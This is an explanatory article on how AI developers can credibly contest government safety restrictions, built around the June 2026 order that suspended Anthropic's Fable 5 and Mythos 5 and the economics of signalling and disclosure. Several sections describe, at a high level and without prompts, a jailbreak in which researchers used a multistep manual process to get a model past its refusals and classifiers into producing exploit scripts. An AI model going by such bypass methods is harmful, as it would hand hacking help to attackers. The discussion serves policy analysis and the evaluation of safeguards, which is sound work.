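# How an AI developer can credibly contest a safety restriction

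## What a safety restriction is, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

A safety restriction is an order, or a request backed by the threat of one, that makes an AI developer withdraw, limit or delay a model because of the harm it might do. The United States first imposed one on a leading model in June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to two models it had launched three days earlier. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every user, and announced the same evening that it thought the government was wrong.

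Outsiders had little reason to take the company's word for that. A developer loses money for as long as a restriction lasts, so it has a motive to object whether or not the restriction is justified. It needs a credible objection, one that a neutral outsider has reason to believe because the developer would be less likely to make it if the restriction were justified. Disputes of this kind go back decades in medicine, aviation, telecommunications and finance, but only a few months in AI, where the Anthropic case is the best documented. Anthropic published two long accounts, while the government never published its reasons in full, and much of the officials' side comes from unnamed sources and one adviser's post on X, so the source of each fact matters a good deal.

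### The forms a restriction can take

A binding order rests on a legal power and carries a penalty. In a letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Such an order is a written document with a date, a signature and a cited statute, and a developer can challenge any of them.

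Officials can also ask for the same thing without using the power, by making a request backed by a threat. They telephone, and because the threat can stay unspoken, the developer has to guess what will follow if it declines. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. In July he told a House committee what would happen to companies that ignored the government's voluntary process for new models, saying they now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). A developer that contests such a request has no document to cite.

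A negotiated limit is one whose terms the two sides agree on. In late June, OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and released it only to a small group of vetted partners, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the arrangement: "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." Whether such a limit counts as a restriction depends on what would have happened if the company had refused, which outsiders seldom learn.

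A court injunction is a judge's order to do something or stop doing it. The judge normally hears both sides first and gives reasons in public. No official did this in June, and no court limited Anthropic's models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a federal court to throw out the order and block it with an injunction, which would have bound the government.

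### Safeguards, jailbreaks and export controls

The dispute was about hacking. Anthropic's Mythos models are very good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let intruders in, and at writing exploits, the code that uses those flaws. People who maintain software want that skill as much as people who attack it. In April 2026 Anthropic therefore gave the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and patch their own flaws before attackers found them.

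Fable 5, the version for everyone else, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with much stronger safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. Training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers, smaller automated systems that check each exchange, block requests or answers that look harmful. Monitoring detects patterns of misuse afterwards. Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests and sometimes block harmless ones, so Anthropic set Fable's to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin.

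A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past some of its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of dangerous help, and a narrow one unlocks little. Anthropic adds a milder class, the minor jailbreak, which unlocks only tasks in the safety margin, where harm was already unlikely. These definitions come from Anthropic, a party to the dispute, which puts every Fable jailbreak reported up to 30 June in the mildest class. A neutral judge would also ask about capability gain, which is how much more a user can do with the disputed model than with tools already available. If a jailbreak gets a model to do what any other model does on request, the gain is close to zero.

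The government used export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains two features of these controls that let the government shut off the models. First, American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export", so the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff as well as its customers overseas. Second, the Commerce Department can put a licence requirement on a single company through a private letter, known as an "is informed" letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the order cut off access for everyone. Lawyers dispute whether a model's reply over the internet is an export at all.

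### From launch to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Relations between Anthropic and the government were bad before Fable 5 launched. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful military use of its models. Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and it went to court over the label. The two sides then quarrelled over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite a Washington Post report that officials approved a list of 111 organisations and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that they suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National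 Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched on Tuesday 9 June, Fable to the public and Mythos to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that in the preceding weeks the company's own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. It is unclear how far the government had agreed to the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved it, but the source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* says only that officials had notice and did not object.

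Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, according to two sources familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

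The two sides give different accounts of the timing of events on Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic describes a call at 1 pm Eastern time that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that nothing had preceded the call. In several calls with senior officials, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

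Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, nearly three hours after a 90-minute deadline set at one o'clock would have expired. By about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5, while Anthropic's other models remained available. Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, but he gave no evidence that this was likely. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), also based on a copy of the letter, notes that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

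### What each side says happened

The fullest statement of the government's case came the next day from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now co-leader of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays his post, which said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails between Fable and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks called the refusal inconsistent for a company that had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, since a bypass that lets people operate such a weapon could hardly be considered minor. He denied that the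 order was connected to the Pentagon quarrel. His account is second-hand, as he presented it as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government. But an unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking similarly told Axios that the order would never have come had Anthropic "moved to fix or pause access".

Anthropic's statement of 12 June does not mention the phone calls. The company wrote that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had "only given us verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order, and found a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It disagreed that such a finding should lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying that standard to every developer would nearly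 stop new releases across the industry. It called the affair a misunderstanding.

These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Sacks accuses Amodei of refusing both to fix the flaw and to withdraw the model. Anthropic neither admits nor denies this in its statement. It argues that the flaw did not warrant a recall, but a company would argue that whether it had turned down a reasonable request for a patch or officials had demanded only a shutdown. The Anthropic source's account of the 1 pm call includes no offer of a fix. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the company declined to withdraw the model voluntarily, since the administration's official says so and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites Politico to the same effect.

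It is unclear what officials meant by "fix". They may have wanted Anthropic to block the one technique that Amazon had found, which it did in under three weeks. Or they may have wanted a Fable that nobody could jailbreak, which Anthropic and many security experts say no developer can currently build. Sacks wrote as if officials wanted the first, but in the press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on guardrails that no one could bypass. *The Once and Future Fable 2*, a commentary from the following Monday that sides with Anthropic on most of the facts, leaves the question open. The distinction matters because refusing to block a known technique would count against Anthropic's judgement in a way that refusing an impossible demand would not.

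The government has a real argument that does not depend on who said what on the phone. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without its safeguards. The public's protection therefore depended on those safeguards, and if they were easy to get around, a government had grounds to step in. Anthropic replies that this jailbreak got around very little of them. This is a factual disagreement that someone with the report and the models could test.

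Officials or people close to them have also offered reasons that go beyond Amazon's report. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the order. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House had the National Security Agency check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that users could remove the guardrails. Kessler, testifying in July, said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation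 (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. These accounts may all be true, but none came with a document that an outsider could read.

### Talks, partial approval and the terms of release

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials on Monday. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that weekend asking the administration to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the order still in place. On Thursday 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak is dangerous.

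Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees could use Mythos without a licence. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, but Lutnick knew who would be using it, whereas Fable was for the general public. He credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

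He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale on Wednesday 1 July. His letter records three commitments by Anthropic:

- to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", in the wording that Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
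- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Anthropic's announcement that day is more concrete. The company promised to give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the partners could test both before a broad release. It would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it built in response. It would also set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. It had already trained a new classifier that, by its own measure, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

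Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's reading of the letter, notes that the terms of the commitments remain undisclosed, and that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The lifting is therefore weak evidence about who was right on 12 June. The government may have come to see the risk as small all along, or it may have found a real risk and got it fixed.

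### What an outsider could not know on 12 June

On the night of the shutdown the public had Anthropic's statement, some anonymous briefing and no published reasons from the government. A developer with a good case had to persuade people who lacked all of the following:

- **What Amazon had found.** Its report was private. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal remarked in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* on how few specifics anyone had released.
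- **Whether other models could do the same.** Anthropic said so at once, but did not publish the fuller list of models it had tested until 30 June.
- **What Lutnick had written.** Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.
- **What else officials had.** The suspicion about China surfaced the next day, with no evidence attached.
- **What Amodei had refused**, if anything: a shutdown, a patch, or a demand that no developer could meet.
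- **Why Amazon spoke up.** Politico's source said that the government had asked for its opinion of the model. Other accounts have Jassy raising the matter himself. Either way, Amazon had at least $13 billion in Anthropic and an obvious interest in Fable's success, which makes its warning harder to wave away.
- **Whether the Pentagon quarrel played any part.** Sacks's denial, when it came, was itself the word of an interested party.
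- **What would end the order.** The licence requirement applied "until further notice", and no one had published a test that Anthropic could pass.

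## Why a company's own objection counts for little, and what adds weight

On 12 June Anthropic had test results that the public could not see. This is normal because a developer builds the model, runs the tests and keeps the usage logs. It usually knows better than any outsider whether a jailbreak is as narrow as the developer claims. But it also wants the restriction lifted, so outsiders have to learn the facts from a party with a reason to slant them.

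Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in the cases of job applicants and sellers. Their answer is that the bigger the difference between how likely a company would be to say or do something if its claim were true and how likely if the claim were false, the more an outsider learns from it.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that is no harder to make when it is false than when it is true. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the standard analysis, models a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The receiver knows what the sender wants and allows for it. Once each side has adjusted to the other, the sender reports only which of several broad bands the truth falls in, and the bands get wider as the two sides' interests move apart. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture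 notes *Cheap Talk*, the sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the message carries no information, which game theorists call babbling.

A developer's objection to a restriction is close to what game theorists call babbling, a message that carries no information. The developer's interests partly overlap with the public's, since a catastrophe involving its model could ruin the company, but it would prefer that officials lift the restriction at most levels of risk. If officials did so whenever a company said that a jailbreak was narrow, companies with broad jailbreaks would say the same, and officials would soon learn to ignore the claim. This can happen without anyone lying, because people who have spent a year building a model can sincerely believe that it is safe.

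Most real statements are a little more credible than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum, with speakers who can lie freely at one end and speakers who can withhold evidence but not falsify it at the other. Anthropic's statement of 12 June contained claims at several points on this continuum. Nobody could check its stated belief that the affair was a misunderstanding. Its claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws was specific enough to be proved false, and being proved wrong would have embarrassed the company. But checking that claim required Amazon's unpublished demonstration, so people in the government and at Amazon were best placed to catch a falsehood.

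### How far an objection should move an outsider

A company's bare objection adds little evidence that a restriction is mistaken, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an outsider initially sees a 30% chance that a restriction is mistaken. Companies under mistaken restrictions object 95% of the time, because a few prefer to stay on good terms with officials. Companies under justified restrictions object 80% of the time, because they lose just as much revenue. An objection should then raise the outsider's estimate only to about 34%.

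In 1,000 such cases, the restriction would be mistaken in 300, and 285 of those companies would object. It would be justified in the other 700, and 560 of those companies would object. So 845 companies would object, and 285 of them, or 34%, would be right. An objection therefore raises the outsider's estimate that the restriction is mistaken from 30% to 34%.

The outsider would have learned more from silence than from an objection. Only 155 companies stay quiet, and 15 of them are under a mistaken restriction, so silence lowers the chance that a company's restriction is mistaken to about 10%. Objecting mostly serves to avoid that inference.

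Neutral testers then examine the disputed claim. They clear the company 90% of the time if the restriction is mistaken and 20% of the time if it is justified. They therefore clear about 257 of the 285 objecting companies that are right and 112 of the 560 that are wrong. An objecting company that they clear is right about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for one that they do not clear.

The general rule, due to the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, works with odds:

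odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the restriction is mistaken ÷ chance of it if the restriction is justified)

The objection multiplies the odds that the company is right by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. The clearance multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.20, or 4.5. Multiplying by both assumes that the company's view does not influence the testers. If the company picked the testers, and they cleared 70% of the companies that were wrong instead of 20%, the same verdict would raise the chance that the company is right only to 40%.

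The starting figure matters a great deal too, and people who trust the government to different degrees will choose different ones.

| Chance at the start that the restriction is mistaken | After the company objects | If testers then clear it | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 37% | 2% |
| 30% | 34% | 70% | 6% |
| 50% | 54% | 84% | 13% |

Someone who initially gives the company a 10% chance of being right will still think the government was probably right after a neutral test supports the company. That is reasonable if the testers clear one in five companies that are wrong.

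### What a stake adds

A company can also make its objection more informative by putting something at risk. The economist Michael Spence explained the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, and every applicant claims to be able. Spence showed that a degree can distinguish able applicants from others even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people can get one more easily. A costly signal in this sense is an act that is worthwhile only for a party whose claim is true.

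Losing money does not by itself add weight to a company's objection. Anthropic lost sales when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the order gave it no choice, so a company with a bad case would have lost sales too.

Suppose that lifting a restriction is worth 100 units to a company, and that reviewers will lift it with probability 0.8 if it is mistaken and 0.2 if it is justified. If requesting a review is free, the company will ask in either case, because it has something to gain and nothing to lose. If the company must first make a nonrefundable payment, its expected gain is 80 minus the payment when the restriction is mistaken and 20 minus the payment when it is justified. Any payment between 20 and 80 therefore makes objecting worthwhile only when the restriction is mistaken.

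The range is wider if the company forfeits the stake only when it loses. A company that is wrong then expects 20 minus 0.8 times the stake, which turns negative once the stake passes 25. A company that is right expects 80 minus 0.2 times the stake, which stays positive up to 400. Any stake between 25 and 400 therefore deters a company that is wrong but not one that is right. This version also costs companies that are right less. The smallest advance payment that deters a company that is wrong is 20, and every company that objects has to pay it, while a stake of just over 25 costs a company that is right about 5 on average.

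A company might pay the full cost of the review in advance. It might also post a bond that it loses if the reviewers find against it, or publicly promise to keep the model off the market in that case. Customers may also penalize a company by leaving if its claims turn out to be false.

An objection counts for much more when the company has something at stake. If the stakes cut the share of wrong companies that object from 80% to 20%, and right companies still object 95% of the time, the objection alone raises the chance that the restriction is mistaken from 30% to 67%.

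There are several ways for this to fail:

- **The reviewers may be poor judges.** If they clear right companies 60% of the time and wrong ones 40%, the range for a payment in advance shrinks to between 40 and 60. If they do no better than a coin toss, no stake separates the two.
- **The stake may be too small for the prize.** A company that gains 500 from a lifted restriction will pay up to 100 in advance even if it is wrong, so a payment of 50 no longer deters it. Fixed fees and fines are weak signals from the largest developers for this reason.
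- **The company may be unable to pay.** A small developer with a good case may not have the money to post a bond, and its failure to do so says little about whether it is right.
- **The company may be sincerely wrong.** Its willingness to bet reveals what it believes. Someone still has to check whether the belief is true.

### When silence counts against a party

A party can show or hide checkable evidence but cannot easily fake it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that hiding such evidence ought to be self-defeating. Jiang (2023), in *Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding*, gives a simple version of Grossman's argument. A manager is selling a firm whose value lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If no manager discloses anything, buyers pay the average, ½. Managers of firms worth more than ½ then prove their value. Buyers conclude that a silent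 firm is worth between 0 and ½, so they pay ¼ for it. Managers of firms worth more than ¼ now have a reason to speak, and buyers then pay only ⅛ for a silent firm. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only managers of worthless firms have nothing to gain by speaking.

The result implies that if a developer has logs that would show whether a jailbreak is narrow, and could publish them without any downside, outsiders should take its silence to mean that the logs would weaken its case. The same applies to officials who have evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

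This result holds only under strict conditions. *Disclosure models* (Jiang, 2025) explains that the audience must know that the party has the evidence, and that disclosure must be free. According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, anti-fraud laws must also be strong enough to keep disclosures truthful. AI safety disputes often fail to meet the first two conditions. Nobody outside the government knew on 12 June what evidence it had, so its silence could have meant that it had little or that it could not share what it had. Publishing a working jailbreak would give it to attackers. The law may bar intelligence agencies from releasing what they know, and a company may have signed confidentiality agreements with its testers.

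Silence can also be prudent when a speaker does not know how its audience will react, as Bond and Zeng (2018) argue in *Silence is Safest*. Anthropic's best evidence was that other public models could find the same flaws. One official might see that as a reason to lift the order, and another as a reason to restrict the other models too. The second reaction was plausible because Amazon's chief executive had already brought up the other leading models with the Treasury Secretary.

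Audiences do not always draw the right conclusion from silence either. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants who could choose whether to share private information revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A party that does disclose can still choose which facts to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who produces a chart on which one model has the lowest lifetime cost. A sensible buyer would wonder what other charts the salesman chose not to show.

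Even with these exceptions, the result is useful in the Anthropic case. Silence counts against a party only when neither danger nor law explains it. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. They had no security reason to withhold a jailbreak from the company whose model it unlocked, so if the jailbreak was their whole case, the lack of written evidence suggests the case was weak. If they also had intelligence about China, secrecy would explain the lack. Anthropic's statement does not mention whether Amodei refused to patch the flaw. Disclosing that would not have helped an attacker, so the omission counts somewhat against the company, although it may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel with officials it was about to negotiate with.

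### How industry's warnings have turned out

Anthropic also made a forecast when it warned that the government's standard, applied to everyone, would nearly stop new releases. Regulated industries have made many such predictions, and researchers have compared some of them with what happened afterwards, mostly for environmental and workplace rules in the United States, where cost forecasts are on record.

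The best-known comparison, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), tests regulators' own forecasts, though it is often cited as evidence that industry exaggerates. It leaves out industry's forecasts because, as the authors explained in their 1999 working paper, firms may overstate costs strategically.

The best guide to the accuracy of industry's own forecasts is *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011). Simpson, an economist at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reviewed ten surveys that compared forecast costs with actual costs. In 1980, the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared industry's and the EPA's forecasts of capital spending with actual spending. In 1997, Hart Hodges compared a dozen forecasts, which Simpson describes as industry's, with actual costs. The White House Office of Management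 and Budget (OMB) published a larger review of regulators' forecasts in 2005.

| Study | Whose forecasts | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett | Industry | 5 rules | Too high for 4 |
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett | EPA | 5 rules | Too high for 3 |
| Hodges | Mostly industry | 12 rules | Too high for all 12, and more than double for 11 |
| Harrington and colleagues | Regulators | 28 rules | Too high for 14, too low for 3 |
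| OMB | Regulators | 40 rules | Too high for 16, too low for 12, about right for 12 |

Simpson also describes a study of 17 EPA rules on fuels and vehicles, in which the agency's forecasts of price rises were usually too high but closer than industry's.

Hodges's clean sweep needs some care, because several of the forecasts that Goodstein and Hodges described in The American Prospect in 1997 came from consultants working for the regulator. The forecasts that clearly came from industry were still far too pessimistic. Chemical companies predicted that controlling benzene emissions would cost $350,000 per plant, then switched to other chemicals and paid almost nothing. Industry expected permits to emit a ton of sulphur dioxide to cost $1,500 and the EPA expected $750, but in 1997 they sold for about $100. Part of that gap came from a generous supply of permits, so Goodstein and Hodges put industry's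 estimates at four to eight times the real compliance costs. In 1974 the head of Firestone's plastics division said that a strict limit on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make PVC, would put the industry on course for "economic disaster", and the regulator's consultant thought that plants could not meet the limit. They met it, and PVC prices rose by about 6%.

Scollo, Lal and colleagues (2003), in *Review of the quality of studies on the economic effects*, collected 97 studies of whether smoking bans hurt restaurants and bars. Of the studies that the tobacco industry supported, 94% concluded that the bans did, while none of the others did. The best-designed studies found no effect or a positive one. An industry study that predicted harm was almost uninformative, because the industry's researchers would nearly always have predicted it.

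Wrong forecasts are not always dishonest, however. Engineers often find cheaper methods once a rule forces them to look. Legal Planet's *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) quotes the EPA, which now says this about its own models. Harrington and colleagues add that an industry's protests often delay a rule, and engineers use the delay to find better methods. Had the rule taken effect at once, the cost might have been close to the original forecast.

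This record bears on only part of a developer's case, because it consists of forecasts of what a rule would cost, while a developer contesting a safety restriction is mainly disputing how dangerous its model is. The record is most relevant to claims that a demand is impossible to meet, such as Anthropic's claim that a model cannot be made to resist every jailbreak. The vinyl chloride case is a reason to be wary of such claims, but many security experts share Anthropic's view, and only a very large advance would prove them wrong. Anthropic's forecast that releases would nearly stop remains untested, because Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic had trained a classifier against one technique, and so never held the industry to the stricter standard.

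### Why regulators err too

Even if industry exaggerates costs, regulators' forecasts may also be inaccurate. Harrington and colleagues found no support at the EPA or the workplace safety agency for the common suspicion that agencies understate the cost of their rules because they benefit from having more of them. Forecasts of total cost there were more often too high than too low. Simpson doubts that the agencies' forecasts are biased in either direction. The average ratio of forecast to outcome can exceed 1 even when forecasts are fair. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, then 100 is a fair forecast, but it is twice the low outcome and two-thirds of the high one, so the average ratio is 1⅓. Simpson compared forecasts with outcomes for 18 rules and could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were right on average, but individual forecasts were often badly wrong, ranging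 from about a fifth of the eventual cost to eleven times it.

Agencies are more prone to overstate a rule's benefits. Harrington and colleagues found that total costs were often lower than predicted because firms cut less pollution than the agency had expected, which also reduced the benefits. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reviewed 34 comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. One study in the set could not rule out that a federal rule against salmonella in eggs had no effect. Another found that credit prices under a renewable fuel rule, which are an upper limit on what the rule added to wholesale fuel prices, were at times as much as 1,400% above the EPA's cost estimate. A fuel company that had warned that the estimate was too low would have been right.

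Agencies sometimes ask for more than they want. Harrington and colleagues describe a conventional wisdom that regulators propose strict rules expecting to soften them, and that staff defend the tactic as a way to make a reluctant industry reveal what it knows. They cite a study in which all twelve rules examined became cheaper during the process. The June order may have worked similarly, whatever officials intended. It began as a ban on all foreign access and ended in promises from Anthropic.

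Fear of blame also pushes officials towards caution. If a model they left on sale helps someone attack a hospital, reporters will ask who allowed it. If they withdraw a harmless model, customers bear the losses, and most will never learn that the withdrawal was needless. An outsider who thinks this pressure is strong should start with a higher chance that a restriction is mistaken, further down the first column of the table of starting chances. The pressure was probably weaker than usual with Fable 5, because every user lost access on the same night and more than 80 security executives and experts protested within days.

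Officials have a reason not to review their own decisions. Agencies rarely study how their rules turned out, and Harrington and colleagues note that the answers may be embarrassing. Simpson points out that such a study can at best show that an official did the job competently. Attaching conditions lets officials lift a restriction without that embarrassment. Lutnick's letter of 30 June tied the end of the controls to Anthropic's commitments, so he could withdraw the order without saying whether it had been right. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 back on sale, so it had good reason to accept those terms.

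## The evidence a company puts forward

Without an official verdict on the June order, outsiders have to rely on the evidence, and most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. A company's own evidence can be valuable, but only if someone who distrusts the company could use it to catch a mistake.

### The parts of a technical objection

An objection that outsiders can check has five parts:

1. The exact claim in dispute. Nobody can check "our model is safe", but people can check "this prompt does not make the model find flaws that other models miss".
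2. The harm alleged, meaning who could do what to whom. Helping a beginner reuse old attack code is a different danger from finding new flaws in hospital software, and a test for one tells little about the other.
3. A comparison with the tools an attacker already has. A restriction can prevent only the harm that the model adds.
4. A test that others can repeat. They need the prompts, the target software, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success.
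5. The result that would prove the company wrong, named before anyone runs the test.

Once a company has named a result that would defeat its case, it cannot easily explain that result away. A company that privately doubts its claim will therefore hesitate to name one, so outsiders can learn something from whether it does.

### Anthropic's comparisons

Anthropic's objection of 12 June combined a factual claim, that other public models could do everything the jailbreak revealed, with a policy judgement, that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to a recall. Someone could accept every test result and still reject the judgement.

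The company had to guess at the alleged harm because Lutnick did not explain in his letter what foreign military intelligence would do with the models. The company ran its tests in response to Amazon's report, so they help show whether the jailbreak gave anyone new abilities, but not whether a China-linked group had got into Mythos, as was suspected.

Anthropic reports that "many less capable models" could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found for Amazon's researchers, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also says that every model it tested could reproduce the one piece of exploit code. It names eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest current Claude model at the time.

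Kimi K2.7 is the strongest example on the list because a Chinese military unit can use a Chinese model whatever the Commerce Department does. If Kimi can do the same work, the order denied such a unit very little, at least with respect to Amazon's finding.

Outsiders could not repeat the test because Anthropic did not publish the prompts or the code that the models examined. It also did not publish how often each model succeeded. A model that "could identify" a flaw might find it once in fifty attempts or every time, and the more reliable model is more useful to an attacker.

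A bigger problem is that the test may have been too easy to settle the question. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic gave a copy of the research, said that Amazon's team had asked three Claude models to review open-source code with known flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Fable 5 refused at first, and the researchers then used "a multistep and manual process" to get scripts out of it. Suppose every model can find ten easy flaws, but of ten hard ones, Fable finds eight without its safeguards and its rivals find one. Every model would score ten on the easy set whether the jailbreak had released all of Fable's skill or none of it, so only the hard set could distinguish those two cases.

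Anthropic says that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That describes what Amazon's researchers got, but not what they would have got by using the technique on harder code. Testers found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing before launch, which gives some reason to think the researchers would not have got much, but those testers were not using this technique.

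Anthropic did not say on 12 June what result would have proved it wrong. It came close in its later post on the rating scale, where it wrote that it would not want attackers to have a jailbreak that let Fable reliably find types of flaw that no other model can find. This suggests a fair test in which neutral testers would collect flaws that the best public models miss, run Amazon's technique on Fable 5 as it stood on 12 June, and count how many the model found. A count near zero would support Anthropic, and a high count would support the government.

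### The safety margin and the new classifier

Second, Anthropic argues that the jailbreak reached only the safety margin. The later post divides requests about hacking into four classes. Fable's classifiers should block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and all high-risk uses, such as writing exploits. They block a large share of low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, and should allow benign uses, such as debugging.

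Most of Amazon's finding fits the low-risk class, provided that the comparison with other models holds. The exploit code is harder to classify because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, yet Fable produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic calls the case borderline and the work routine defence. In Moussouris's account, the scripts tested whether a patch worked, which helps explain why. Such a script has to trigger the flaw, so the same code can serve as a test or an attack. Anthropic's answer is reasonable, but its detailed list is weaker evidence because the company published it only after the dispute and could have written it to fit the jailbreak.

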